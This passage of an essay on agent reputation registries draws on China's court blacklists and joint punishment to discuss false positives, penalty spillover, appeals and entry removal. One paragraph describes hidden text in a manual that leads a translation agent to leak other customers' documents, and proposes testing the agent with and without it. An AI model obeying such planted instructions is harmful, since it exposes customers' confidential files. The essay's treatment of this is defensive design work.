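The registry could make the same mistakes about the furniture importer's translation agent. Suppose a thief steals the key the agent uses to sign messages, takes payment from thirty customers and delivers nothing. Every signature is valid, so the registry would blame the agent's operator, much as the court blamed Gu. The registry should therefore let operators cancel a stolen key, and it should publish the time of cancellation and attribute nothing signed afterwards to them. This works only if customers check whether a key has been cancelled. A bank still accepted Gu's card after he had reported it lost.

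A dishonest operator could cheat customers and then claim that someone had stolen its key. A theft report filed before the first complaint is much stronger evidence of a real theft than one filed afterwards. Investigators can also check whether the money went to a wallet the operator had used before, though a careful cheat would use a new one.

An agent can also do harm because someone else misled it, for example with hidden text in a manual telling it to leak other customers' documents. If the agent obeys, the registry needs to stop the leak quickly, but listing the operator as a fraudster would misclassify the error. The registry could run a copy of the agent several times with the hidden text and several times without it. If the agent leaks documents only when the text is present, it has a security weakness, and there is no sign that the operator told it to steal. Investigators would still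 have to find out who wrote the text, since an operator could plant it as an excuse.

Honest faults in an agent are easy to mistake for fraud because software repeats them. If a human translator leaves "not" out of thirty safety warnings, customers may reasonably suspect intent, but a translation agent could do the same because of one bad update. Investigators should check whether the errors began with a software change, whether they affected every customer and whether the operator gained from them.

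Finally, a competitor might invent complaints, so the registry should require the delivered file and proof of the order and payment before counting a complaint. The competitor could still buy a real translation and lie about its quality, in which case someone independent would have to read it.

An operator that knows about a fault and could fix it or refund the customers, but does nothing, is more like a debtor who refuses to pay than one who has no money. A registry could therefore base most listings on what the operator did after a warning. Silence alone is weak evidence of refusal, because the warning may never have arrived, as with Gu's summons, or may have looked like a scam.

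A registry could use the following grounds.

| Ground for listing | Evidence needed | What the registry must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately taking money without doing the work | Orders, payments and delivered files, plus signs that the operator planned or profited from the failure | A stolen key or an honest fault |
| Leaving a dangerous fault in place | A test that reproduces the fault, proof that the operator received a warning, and a failed retest after the deadline | A fault the operator has already fixed |
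| Refusing to obey a refund decision | The decision, proof that it reached the operator, and evidence that the operator can pay | An operator with no money or no notice |
| Faking feedback or complaints | Evidence that one party controlled the accounts and that the reported jobs did not happen | Unrelated customers of one exchange, or an honest complaint that was mistaken |

If the operator had deposited a stake, the registry could take the refund from it instead of listing the operator for refusing.

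These requirements would let some offenders escape, especially those who can pass off fraud as a fault. A registry could reduce that risk by imposing a short suspension or giving buyers a factual warning in uncertain cases. It could then reserve accusations of fraud for cases with evidence of intent.

### Why an accurate detector can list mostly innocent agents

A large registry could not examine every agent by hand, so it would probably use software to look for misconduct. Suppose it screens 100,000 agents, 1,000 of which (1 per cent) misbehave. Suppose also that the software catches 95 per cent of the offenders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

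Of the 1,000 offenders, the detector correctly flags 950. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 99,000 innocent agents, or 1,980. If the registry lists every agent the detector flags, it lists 2,930 agents, and about 68 per cent of the listings are wrong. The share is this high because innocent agents outnumber offenders by 99 to one.

In general, if a share *b* of agents misbehave, and the detector catches a share *s* of the offenders and wrongly flags a share *f* of the innocent, then

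share of listings that are wrong = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bs*].

To cut the share of listed agents that are innocent to 5 per cent without missing more offenders, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent agent in 2,000. Catching every offender would barely reduce the share, since the registry would then list 1,000 offenders and the same 1,980 innocent agents.

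A second check helps much more. Suppose a reviewer checks every agent the detector flags and is equally accurate, but makes mistakes for unrelated reasons. The reviewer confirms the flags on 95 per cent of the 950 offenders and 2 per cent of the 1,980 innocent agents. The last row of the table shows the result if the reviewer instead repeats half of the detector's false alarms, perhaps because both relied on the same invented complaints.

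| | Offenders listed | Innocent agents listed | Wrong listings | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 1,980 | 68% | 50 |
| With an independent second check | about 903 | about 40 | 4% | about 97 |
| With a second check that repeats half the false alarms | about 903 | about 1,010 | 53% | about 97 |

A second AI model reading the same complaints may add little, even if it is very accurate in other tests. An independent check would use different evidence, such as the delivered translation or the payment records.

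The independent check spares about 1,940 innocent agents but misses about 47 more offenders, or roughly 41 agents spared for each extra offender missed. In the earlier example, an agent earning $10 a day lost about $260 from a 30-day exclusion. At that loss per agent, the check is worthwhile if each extra missed offender would do less than about $10,000 of harm, before counting the cost of 2,930 reviews. For an agent that handles large sums, the registry could freeze payments while it reviews the case rather than skip the review.

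The share of listings that are wrong also depends on which agents the registry screens. If it examines only agents with documented complaints, and a fifth of those agents misbehave, the same detector, used alone, would be wrong in about 8 per cent of its listings. Chinese courts have a similar advantage because they consider only debtors who have already lost a case and failed to pay. An agent registry would lose this advantage if rivals could easily file complaints about honest sellers.

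Repeated screening makes the problem worse. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would wrongly flag about 22 per cent of innocent agents at least once within a year. In practice, it might keep flagging the same unusual but honest agents. Fewer agents would then be wrongly flagged overall, but those agents would have to clear their names repeatedly.

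All of these numbers are assumptions. A registry can't measure its error rates unless someone has established the truth in some cases. It could start by having independent reviewers investigate a random sample of its listings. If they examined 200 and found 30 wrong, the true share of wrong listings would probably be between 11 and 21 per cent. They would also need to sample unlisted agents to estimate how many offenders the registry had missed. Counting successful appeals would be easier but misleading, since Gu lost both of his requests for a retrial.

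## Limiting what follows from a listing

Even a correct listing can do too much damage if everyone who reads the list adds a penalty. When a Chinese court lists Chen over money she owes her tile supplier, the entry goes to dozens of agencies that have nothing to do with the debt, and many of them can restrict her, a practice officials call joint punishment.

### How joint punishment works

The agencies agree on the penalties in advance, in a memorandum of understanding. In March 2014 the Supreme People's Court and seven other bodies, including the police ministry, the aviation regulator and the national railway company, signed one to restrict debtors' spending. By January 2016 the court had 43 partners.

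The 2016 agreement, which Supreme People's Court Monitor summarises, left the court in charge of updating the list. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, ran the website and platform for sharing it. The other institutions promised to have their local offices apply the penalties and to report every quarter. They already had the power to impose these penalties, but now a single court decision about a debt could trigger all of them.

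The agreement's measures fall into 32 groups. If Chen bid to tile a public school, procurement officials could exclude her. She could also miss out on a government job, a subsidy or a senior post at a bank. Other measures covered bond issues, state forest land and the honorary title of "moral model". Some were effectively bans, while others told officials to "consider seriously" that an applicant was a debtor. Supreme People's Court Monitor asked how front-line staff should apply such phrases. An official who feared blame could easily read them as an instruction to refuse.

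Other agencies used the same design. The Supreme People's Court later joined 43 other bodies in an agreement to penalise companies that seriously broke the rules on official statistics. The signatories included the tobacco regulator and the national women's federation, and the agreement repeated the slogan "untrustworthy in one place, restricted everywhere".

Under this design, the total penalty depends more on how many bodies have signed than on how much harm the listed party did. Chen, who owes 300,000 yuan, faces the same measures as a developer who owes 300 million.

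In practice, the penalties were less consistent than the agreements suggest, partly because people had to apply them. Schaefer (2020), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, found no known case of automatically collected data leading to a penalty without a human regulator's involvement. That gave regulators a chance to notice absurd results, but a marketplace that uses software to block agents may have nobody to check for them.

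### Who else the penalties reached

The rules deliberately extended some penalties to company officers. A company can't fly or stay in a hotel, so restricting its spending has little effect unless the restriction also covers the people who decide whether it pays. The 2014 memorandum already covered such officers. But a legal representative may have no control over the company, like Fu, the student who sold a face scan for 700 yuan.

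Penalties also spread from people to firms. Under the 2016 agreement, lenders were to check whether a company's directors, senior managers or controllers were on the court list and, if so, examine the company's application strictly. If Chen sat on the board of her brother's company, the company could have trouble borrowing even though it owed the tile supplier nothing. Schaefer also mentions anecdotal reports that a manager's personal record could unofficially affect a firm.

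Losing bids and loans hurts a listed firm's employees and suppliers too. It may even hurt the creditor, since a builder who can't bid for public work has less money to pay an old debt.

Children lost access to fee-paying private schools because the rules treat high fees as luxury spending, and require that the money go to the creditor first. The agreement applied this restriction to the children of a defaulting company's officers as well as those of individual debtors, so a child could have to change schools over a debt that neither parent personally owed.

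No national rule extended this to universities. Still, Caixin's *China Urgently Needs Standardized Punishments for Credit Violations* (2019) described a student who might lose the chance to attend university because of his father's "low credit score", and called such cases guilt by association. This may be the student whose case Horsley described. The national rules do allow limits on entering or returning to education for people who themselves refuse or evade military service.

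Some local courts also shamed debtors in ways the national rules did not spell out, even after the 2016 agreement added the main news websites to the permitted outlets. Some put debtors' photographs on electronic billboards, and some had phone companies replace the ringing tone with a message saying that the person had defaulted on a judgment. Anyone who calls hears such a message, including customers, relatives and a child's teacher. It also resembles the debt collectors' tactic in *Angry Borrowers*, which made borrowers more likely to default.

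Caixin blamed much of the expansion on local governments, which were competing to write credit rules and had too much freedom to interpret them. Some had made smoking in the wrong place or travelling without a ticket punishable by several departments. It also argued that harsher penalties and wider discretion give people more reason to bribe officials. An agent registry whose entries could close a business would create the same incentive.

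### How the government narrowed the penalties

The Supreme People's Court's guideline of December 2019, which introduced grace periods, also addressed some of the harm to people other than the debtor. According to Xinhua, courts were to apply the private-school restriction precisely, talk to the children and their schools, and protect the children's legal right to education. A company's former legal representative could ask a court to lift the spending restrictions with proof that they neither controlled the company nor were directly responsible for the unpaid debt. A debtor could also get permission to use planes and fast trains for up to a month in an emergency, such as serious illness, a close relative's funeral or an important exam.

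These exceptions did not solve the wider legal problem. Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that a Hubei judge questioned in 2016 whether spending restrictions were compatible with constitutional rights, since only national law and the top court's interpretations of it could limit personal freedom. The agreement was not a standard type of legal document, and its status was unclear.

In December 2020, the State Council's general office required every blacklist and every penalty that reduced someone's rights to have a basis in a law, a regulation or a central policy document (*Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking*, translated by DigiChina, 2020). Penalties had to fit the type and seriousness of the breach. An agency that thought the law too lenient had to propose changing it rather than add a punishment itself. Agencies also could not force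 banks or trade associations to punish anyone. Agencies had until the end of 2021 to revise existing lists, after which the government would abolish any that still broke the rules.

The requirement restrains a city government much more than it restrains the central leadership, because Party and State Council policy documents count as a sufficient basis, and the leadership can issue those without passing a law.

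The NDRC and the central bank then drew up a national list of permitted penalties. NDRC's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）* (2021), roughly "national basic list of penalties for untrustworthiness", contained 14 measures in three categories. Some measures, such as bans on working in an industry, reduce a party's rights. Others change how officials treat a party, for example by inspecting it more often. The rest are decisions that private organisations make for themselves, such as stricter lending.

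The 2026 edition also has 14 measures. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported in April that this edition would last two years and replace the 2025 one. *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai, says the list is meant to stop localities and departments from expanding penalties and to keep one lapse from affecting someone for life.

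### What the limits left in place

The 14 measures in NDRC's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025) cover far more than 14 penalties. The first measure alone includes dozens of bans, on activities ranging from bidding for public contracts to importing cosmetics. Another measure is inclusion on a blacklist, and the document names about 40 blacklists.

Most of the industry bans are fairly narrow. A food company that loses its licence can't apply for another for a set period, and someone penalised for endorsing a product in a false advertisement can't endorse products for three years. In each case the ban covers the activity in which the person or firm broke the rules.

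The court list is the main exception. Debtors on it still face limits on government procurement, public-sector jobs, bond issues and the use of state forest land, much as they did under the 2016 agreement. The travel restrictions still cover company officers, and their children still can't attend expensive private schools. The government has given these penalties a clearer basis but kept most of them.

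The 2025 edition even loosened one restriction on officials. The 2021 edition generally barred public bodies from imposing any penalty outside the list. The 2025 edition applies that bar only to penalties that reduce rights or add duties, and it lets local authorities draw up supplementary lists of other measures. Extra inspections may not count as a loss of rights, but they can still take up a lot of a small business's time.

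The 2025 edition still provides for sending negative records to banks, credit agencies and other businesses, which can decide for themselves how to use them. This complies with the 2020 ban on forcing banks to punish people, but a listed firm still can't borrow if every bank independently refuses it.

The number of lists is still growing. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reported in July that China's financial regulator would start a new list in October. The market regulator's new rules for its existing list took effect on 15 July, according to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026).

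In November the NDRC and the central bank extended joint action to rewards. Xinhua reported that their new list had more than 200 rewards, including easier air travel, financial services and online membership benefits from private companies. Agencies send the names of the parties they approve to the same national platform. Losing a perk does less harm than losing access to a market, so rewards are a milder way to use a shared record, as long as the perks don't become necessities.

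### One listed agent out of 200

An agent registry faces the same choice about how far a listing should reach. Suppose the company behind the translation agent runs 200 agents, each with 30 customers. Of these, 20 translate documents and 180 keep accounts for small businesses. A registry lists one translation agent after a bad update makes it leave out safety warnings. The other 19 translation agents received the same update, but the bookkeeping agents did not. All 200 use a language model that also runs 5,000 agents for other operators, and each of those agents also has 30 customers.

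| What the entry blocks | Agents blocked | Customers who lose service | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed agent | 1 | 30 | 570 customers still use agents with the same fault |
| The operator's translation agents | 20 | 600 | The operator could relabel its translation service |
| Everything the operator runs | 200 | 6,000 | 5,400 bookkeeping customers lose a service that works |
| Every agent on the same model | 5,200 | 156,000 | 150,000 customers of other operators lose service over an update their agents never received |

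Blocking only the listed agent leaves most of the danger in place. Blocking the whole operator stops the faulty translations, but it could also leave a café without its accounts a week before a tax deadline. The café never bought a translation and had no influence over the update. It is in a similar position to a child who has to leave school because a parent's company is in debt.

Blocking a model would be reasonable only if the model caused the fault. If every agent using it obeyed hidden instructions in documents, for example, a registry could bar those agents from handling confidential files. The registry should still let operators show that their own safeguards prevent the problem.

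Schaefer reported that Chinese officials faced a similar question in 2020, when they were still working out whether to blacklist a parent company if several of its shops each committed one violation. A parent with hundreds of shops will collect more violations than a parent with two, even if both manage their shops equally well.

If a listing for any one agent blocked its whole operator, large operators would often be blocked by mistake. Suppose a registry wrongly lists 0.1 per cent of innocent agents a year and its mistakes are independent. An honest operator with one agent would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being blocked that year, but an honest operator with 200 would have a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. A registry should therefore check what share of an operator's agents misbehaved, and whether they did so for the same reason, before it widens a ban.

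### When other services copy the entry

Such mistakes do more harm when marketplaces copy each other's lists. Suppose 100,000 innocent agents trade on ten marketplaces, each of which wrongly lists 0.1 per cent of them a year. If the marketplaces keep their lists separate, they make about 1,000 wrongful exclusions a year. If every marketplace automatically copies the others, nearly 1,000 agents lose access to all ten, which makes about 9,960 exclusions.

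The honest operator with 200 agents would be even worse off. It would have 2,000 chances of a mistake, one for each agent on each marketplace, and the probability of at least one mistake would rise to about 86 per cent. If the marketplaces also block whole operators, a single mistake on one marketplace could shut down all its agents on every marketplace.

Copying also makes correct listings more effective. An agent that earns the same amount on each of ten marketplaces loses ten times as much if all of them exclude it as it would if only one did, and a cheat can't move to the next one. Automatic copying is therefore worthwhile only if the entries are accurate enough. In the earlier screening example, sharing the detector's unchecked list would mostly spread false accusations.

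The restrictions that follow from an entry can also widen as other services act on it. The first marketplace may block one translation agent. A second may look up the operator and block all 200 of its agents. A payment service may then freeze the operator's wallet, which prevents the operator from refunding the customers it harmed. Each service may think it is only following the original decision, although nobody has decided that the operator's bookkeeping agents are unsafe.

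### The case for broad penalties

Narrow bans are easy to dodge. If a marketplace blocks one of an operator's 20 translation agents, the operator can send its customers to the other 19 or start a new one under a new identity. Chinese debtors who carried on business through new companies show why a penalty sometimes has to apply to the people in control.

Broad bans also deter cheating that registries rarely detect. Suppose each of the 200 agents earns $10 a day, so a 30-day exclusion costs about $260 per agent, as in the earlier example. If the operator takes $35 in advance from each of one agent's 30 customers and delivers nothing, it gains up to $1,050.

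| Ban for 30 days | Loss to the operator | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $1,050 theft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $260 at most | No chance is high enough |
| All 20 translation agents | $5,200 | About 20% |
| All 200 agents | $52,000 | About 2% |

A ban on translation would deter such thefts if the registry caught at least a quarter of them. But if the operator cheated through all 20 translation agents at once, it could take $21,000, and losing $5,200 from the ban wouldn't deter that even if detection were certain. A ban on everything the operator runs would deter these larger thefts if the registry caught about 40 per cent of them.

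This is a good argument for a heavy penalty on the operator, but the penalty need not be exclusion. A stake of $25,000, for example, would make the larger theft unprofitable if the registry always caught it, without interrupting anyone's bookkeeping. Broad exclusion makes more sense for operators that have no stake and have planned a fraud, especially if their other services hold customers' money.

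### Matching the restriction to the fault

A registry can avoid much of the spillover by asking what caused the misconduct and restricting whatever shares that cause.

| Cause | Possible restriction |
|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen key | Block that key and let the operator resume with a new one |
| A bad update affected the translation agents | Stop new translation jobs until each agent passes a test |
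| The operator planned a fraud | Bar the operator and the people who control it from holding customers' money in any activity |
| The language model has a known weakness | Warn buyers and require a test before risky jobs |

These restrictions depend on an investigation, which takes time. Meanwhile, the marketplace could stop the agent from taking new customers, or hold payments in escrow so that an honest translator can keep working. If the agent repeatedly fails, the marketplace can cap the size of its jobs before eventually excluding it, so that the operator still has something to lose after the first penalty.

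A shared entry should state the activity, the evidence and the restriction that the first marketplace imposed. Other marketplaces can then decide whether the conduct matters for what they sell. A marketplace that deals only in bookkeeping could ignore a translation error but might reasonably refuse an operator that stole money. Reviewing each entry takes longer than copying blocks automatically, and a fraudster could use the delay to cheat people elsewhere. For urgent dangers, such as an agent that steals payment keys, marketplaces could agree to copy a block for two or three days while they examine the evidence.

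Even if copying a restriction is optional, marketplaces, like Chinese banks, could all choose to refuse a listed operator. A registry could discourage this by requiring members to record their own reason for any restriction that lasts beyond the emergency period.

Finally, the registry should protect customers who already depend on a blocked agent. They need time to download their files, finish work they have paid for and move to another provider. An agent that is leaking documents should stop processing them immediately, but the operator can still return customers' data by another route. A payment freeze should likewise allow refunds. The Chinese court's emergency travel rule similarly permits one necessary trip without ending the wider restriction. For the café with a tax deadline, the equivalent would be a few more weeks of bookkeeping while the operator takes no new customers.

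## Giving notice, hearing appeals and removing entries

Even a narrow restriction harms an operator that did nothing wrong, so a registry needs a way to remove mistaken entries. Chinese law gives listed debtors and companies several ways to object, but these procedures work much less well in practice than on paper.

### Objecting to the court

Suppose Chen has paid the tile supplier in full, but the court credits the money to the wrong case and lists her for refusing to pay. Under the 2017 provisions of the Supreme People's Court, she can apply in writing to the court that listed her, arguing that it should never have listed her, that details in the entry are wrong, or that it should have deleted the entry by now. The court has 15 days to review the application and, if it agrees with her, three working days to correct the record. If it refuses, she has ten days to ask the next court up to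 reconsider, and that court has 15 days to decide.

The entry stays in force during the reconsideration. If both courts took all the time they are allowed, Chen couldn't fly for at least a month over a debt she had already paid. An agent earning $10 a day would lose $300 over 30 days, even if it won its appeal. The provisions make court staff answerable for breaking the rules on publishing and deleting entries, but don't offer the debtor compensation.

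This procedure deals only with the listing and does not reopen the judgment behind it. Gu, the security guard whose cancelled identity card a stranger used to borrow money, therefore needed a retrial. People also have to know about an entry before they can object to it, and two well-known cases suggest that courts have not always made sure they knew.

### Li Xiaolin and Liu Hu

In 2013 the lawyer Li Xiaolin defended a man accused of rape and gave the man's family a copy of his defence statement. They posted it online without Li's knowledge. The alleged victim sued Li for defamation, and in 2015 a Beijing court ordered him to apologise. He sent the court a written apology and thought the matter was closed.

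In 2016, a man on a work trip more than 1,200 miles from home tried to buy a plane ticket and discovered that he was on a court blacklist. The court had rejected his apology as insincere, partly because he had dated it 1 April. Three weeks passed before an official would talk to him. He wrote a second apology, and the court removed him from the list that stopped him travelling. But nobody had told him that he was also on another list, which barred him from applying for credit cards. When Human Rights Watch described the case in December 2017, the court was asking for a third apology.

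The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case over a 2013 article accusing someone of extortion. The court said it would publish an apology in a newspaper on his behalf and at his expense, so he wired it the money. Months later he found he couldn't buy plane tickets, and a court official told him only then that the payment had not arrived. He corrected the mistake immediately, but the court now wanted several times the usual price of such an apology. He sued the court for abusing its power. When an article about his case was published, he had received no response and was still on the blacklist.

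The article mostly gives the two men's side. Still, if the court's explanation to Liu was true, a phone call about the missing payment could have prevented his listing. Li's problem was harder to solve because the sincerity of an apology, unlike a payment, can't be proved. So a registry should make removal depend on something the listed party can demonstrate, such as a refund or a passed test.

### Suing over an agency's blacklist

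A company on a regulator's blacklist can ask for administrative review, in which another authority reconsiders the decision, or it can sue. Von Blomberg and Yu studied court decisions in these lawsuits and found that companies often had trouble working out whom to sue. In one case, a construction bureau in Jiangsu province blacklisted a company for not paying migrant workers, and a different agency then barred the company from public bidding. The company sued the bureau, but the court ruled that it should have sued the other agency. In other cases, courts held that the agency in charge of the blacklist was the correct defendant.

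A second obstacle is that courts regularly refuse to treat a listing as a punishment. A punishment would require the agency to warn the company and let it defend itself first. Tianheng, a construction management company in Hangzhou, was put on a public list for 24 months for submitting forged documents, and the listing effectively ended its business for that period. The company argued that the listing was a punishment, but courts at three levels held that the agency was only carrying out its duty to record and publish its decisions.

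Another builder, Lianfa, initially won its case because a housing agency had penalised it without a legal basis. The appeal court reversed the ruling, reasoning that the system for disciplining untrustworthy conduct had to be perfected. That is a weak reason to uphold an unlawful penalty, since the same argument would justify almost any mistake.

Some companies have successfully challenged their listings in court. Courts sometimes accept that a listing affects a company's rights, whether or not it is a punishment, and then check whether the agency had the authority to impose it. More local rules now require agencies to give notice before listing anyone. In the Deyang case described earlier, the Jingyang District Court upheld the right to be heard, and the agency's failure to respect that right was enough to decide the case.

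Chinese legal scholars have raised broader objections to joint punishment. They argue that it can be out of proportion to the offence, punish the same offence twice, or impose penalties unrelated to it, according to *Debating the Legality of Social Credit Measures in China* (von Blomberg and Ahl, 2024). The review found signs that recent legislation was responding to these criticisms.

Even a company that wins its case may get little more than the removal of its name from the agency's website, while news reports and other copies stay online. China's Administrative Litigation Law allows courts to order apologies and compensation, but von Blomberg and Yu found no social credit case in which a court had done so. Unpublished decisions may include such cases. The study's conclusion that only an objection before publication can protect a company effectively still seems right, because customers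 may remember the listing even after a court rules against it.

### Disputed entries and uncorrected copies

Klöber's 2023 study of accuracy rules also found that some ministries' documents provided no way to object to a record. Where objections were allowed, provinces often required an agency to check the record within days, while ministries tended to allow weeks. The State Council had called for suspending penalties during these checks, but few of the documents provided for this, and some ministries and the top court explicitly ruled it out.

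Almost two-thirds of the provincial documents adopted the compromise of marking the record as disputed until the agency had checked it. A careful reader can then wait or ask for more information. But the mark doesn't help a company if a bank's software rejects every listed applicant.

The rules on passing on corrections were limited. Where they existed, they often required an agency to inform only the other bodies that supplied the information, which may leave out a bank or website that had only used it. The listed party might not hear about a correction either, unless it resulted from that party's own objection. One would expect such rules to lead to problems like Li's second list and the bank that never heard about a customer's removal, though Klöber studied the documents and did not measure how often corrections were not passed on.

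### Grace periods and credit repair

The grace periods of one to three months give a debtor a chance to act before an entry becomes public. According to Xinhua, courts decide whether to grant one based on how determined the debtor is to pay and how serious the case is. A grace period would have given someone like Liu time to find the missing payment, if the court had told him about it.

Credit repair comes later, and applicants must accept the record and show that they have put things right. 刘 reported that the 2.821 million exits through credit repair in 2024 were 35.4 per cent more than in 2023. These exits don't show whether appeals work, because someone who objects is claiming that the record is wrong.

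New national rules on credit repair took effect on 1 April 2026. They make repair a right, except where a law or central policy excludes it. They define repair as ending the publication, sharing and use of a negative record and lifting the penalties that came with it. The national platform must also update the party's status, which should help people in Li's position if banks and agencies act on the update.

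CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's summary, describes three levels of record. Ministries can set different standards for their own industries.

| Level | Examples | How long the record is public |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Losing a licence, an order to close, a place on a serious offenders' list | 1 to 3 years |
| General | A large fine, confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
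| Minor | A warning, a small fine | Up to 3 months, or not at all |

Suppose a regulator fines a noodle factory a large sum for false labels. After three months, the factory can apply through the Credit China website to have the record removed. It must include proof that it has paid the fine and changed the labels, and a signed promise that its documents are genuine. The website's operators have ten working days to reply, or twenty if the case is complex. If the factory never applies, the record comes down after a year. If it submits fake documents, it gets a new record that stays public for three years, and it can't have the original one removed during that time.

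These rules work well for a factory that did use false labels. But a factory that the regulator confused with another would have to wait three months and then prove it had corrected something it never did. It might apply for removal anyway, because that could be much quicker than suing. An agent registry should keep appeals against mistaken listings separate from removal after repair, so that an operator in a hurry doesn't have to admit to something it didn't do. If the registry offers only repair, the people running it will also never learn how many listings were wrong.

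Repair can also fail when a removal passes from the agency to the website. According to the Yinchuan government's summary, for lists of serious offenders, the body that listed the offender handles the application, and Credit China must take the entry down within three working days of receiving the removal. That deadline doesn't start until the listing body sends the removal.

China's central bank has shown that entries can be removed automatically. In December 2025 the People's Bank of China announced that, as a one-off measure, it would clear overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from its credit reports. The debts had to date from 2020 to 2025, and the borrower had to repay them in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers didn't have to apply or pay a fee, and the bank warned that anyone asking for money to arrange it was a fraudster. The measure helped people who had paid late, and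 had nothing to do with errors or the court list. But a registry could use the same approach to correct its own mistakes. If it finds that a faulty detector listed 500 agents, it should clear all of them without waiting for each one to appeal.

### Deleting or annotating a record

When the central bank clears a late payment, it changes the borrower's repayment status to normal and the overdue amount to zero, so lenders who look later see no sign of it. Some other Chinese schemes keep the negative record and add a note explaining the repair. Von Blomberg and Yu see this as a possible answer to the lasting damage of publicity. Someone who finds an old copy of the accusation can then look up how the case ended, but may find only the old copy if the official record has been removed.

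Annotating an entry harms innocent people because the accusation still appears every time someone looks them up. It is also risky when software reads the entries, because a purchasing agent that counts negative entries may include those marked "cleared".

How a registry ends an entry should depend on the reason for ending it. China Justice Observer's *Rebuild Credit after Discipline?* (2023), which describes an earlier trial version of the repair rules, points out that repair changes the information about someone's conduct but not the conduct. If a translation agent did leave out safety warnings and its operator then fixed the fault, buyers may reasonably want to know both facts for a while. If the registry listed the wrong agent, there is no conduct to report. It should remove the entry from public view and publish a correction that anyone with an old copy can find. It should also keep a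 private copy, because reviewers need a record of the registry's errors to measure its error rate.

### Revocation and replies under ERC-8004

Suppose a customer tries to give one translation agent a bad rating but enters another agent's number. Under ERC-8004, the customer can revoke the rating. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that the registry then leaves the rating out of the average but flags the record instead of deleting it, so anyone reading the blockchain can still see both the rating and the revocation.

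Only the customer who posted a rating can revoke it, so the rating stays if the customer refuses or has stopped using the wallet that posted it. Anyone, including the agent's operator, can attach a reply. The draft on Ethereum's standards site gives the examples of an agent showing that it paid a refund and an outside service marking a rating as spam. But a reply doesn't change the average, and a hostile stranger could post one under a good review. The standard doesn't require anyone to read the replies, decide who is right or respond by a deadline. An operator who isn't watching the registry may not know about the rating.

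Websites that display the records can make revocation less useful. Quicknode's site removes a revoked rating from an agent's feedback score but lowers the agent's reliability score if customers revoke often. This could expose a seller who pressures customers to withdraw complaints, but it also penalises a seller whose customers honestly correct mistakes. A rival could also try to lower a seller's reliability score by posting ratings and then revoking them.

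In the online discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, one participant proposed having an outside arbitrator settle disputed incident reports. Anyone reporting an incident would deposit a small bond, and the report would be marked as pending for a short time. During that time, the accused agent could challenge the report by depositing its own bond. The arbitrator would then decide, and the winner would take both bonds. If nobody challenged the report, it would become active and the reporter would get the bond back.

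The bond discourages spam, and the pending status gives the operator time to respond before the report counts. The rule for unchallenged reports is the weakness, because an operator who missed the message or couldn't afford the bond would lose automatically, much as Gu lost a lawsuit he didn't know about.

Kleros, an online arbitration service, has built a working version of a different design on a test network. Agents deposit a bond to join a list of verified agents, and anyone can challenge an agent's place on the list before human jurors. Software records a rating of 95 for each verified agent in the ERC-8004 registry. If the jurors remove an agent, the software revokes that rating and gives the agent −95. An agent that leaves voluntarily only loses its rating. Each rating links to the evidence and the outcome of any dispute.

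This gives a dispute a definite end, but only for Kleros's own ratings. A ruling in the translator's favour would not remove a customer's false rating, because only that customer's wallet can revoke it. Other websites don't have to use the result either. Quicknode's feedback score excludes values below zero, so the −95 would not affect it.

### Revoking a certificate

Name-based systems such as the Agent Name Service can cancel an agent's credentials more decisively. On the web, the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it before it expires, and software that checks for revocation will then refuse it. If someone steals the translator's key, revoking the translator's certificate stops the thief from posing as the translator to anyone who checks. The operator can then get a new certificate for the same name and keep working.

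The certificate authority is well placed to handle a stolen key but not complaints about the agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* points out that web certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. An authority that knows who controls a domain has no special knowledge of whether the owner translates well. If it revoked certificates over customer complaints, it would need the same notice and appeals as a blacklist, and a mistaken revocation would cut the agent off everywhere that relies on its name.

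Revocation also depends on up-to-date checks. A buyer that relies on an old offline receipt from the Agent Name Service would not learn that the authority has since revoked the certificate.

### A procedure for agent registries

If a marketplace receives three documented complaints that a translation agent leaves out safety warnings, it should first send the operator the complaints and the delivered files, and say what restriction it is considering. Because a genuine notice can look like a scam, the marketplace should sign it and show it in the operator's account. It should also send the notice to a second contact address and ask the operator to confirm receipt. If the operator doesn't reply, that can justify keeping a temporary restriction, but an operator who never received the notice should be able to reopen the case later.

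Next, the marketplace could mark the agent as "under review" for translation jobs and hold new payments in escrow. Only people about to buy from the agent need to see the mark, because a permanent public notice would cause much of the same harm as a listing before anyone had decided the case. Software that reads the record should receive the status and the permitted actions in a format that clearly distinguishes a review from a ban.

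The operator might have seven days to reply, and the marketplace another seven to decide. If the marketplace misses its deadline, the restriction should lapse, unless the operator caused the delay. The party that can prevent a delay then bears its consequences. Chen, by contrast, stays on the court list while the judges consider her objection.

The marketplace's staff can make the first decision, but an appeal should go to someone who had no part in it and doesn't earn more by upholding bans. If the dispute is over a Polish translation, that person needs to read Polish. They should give written reasons and have the power to order a correction. Under ERC-8004, no one has that power over a customer's rating. The appeal fee for a small business should be low or refundable. Otherwise, the poorest operators will accept false entries they can't afford to challenge.

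Companies in China have had to guess which agency to sue, so each shared entry should name the marketplace that made the original finding. That marketplace would hear disputes about the facts, and any other marketplace would hear disputes about restrictions it had added. When the original marketplace changes an entry, it should send a signed correction to everyone who received the entry and keep asking until they confirm.

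Some recipients will still ignore the message. A stronger safeguard is to make every copied entry expire after, say, seven days unless the recipient fetches a fresh one. An outdated accusation would then disappear even if nobody remembered to correct it. But a long outage at the original marketplace would also let real offenders back in, so recipients could keep entries for proven fraud longer.

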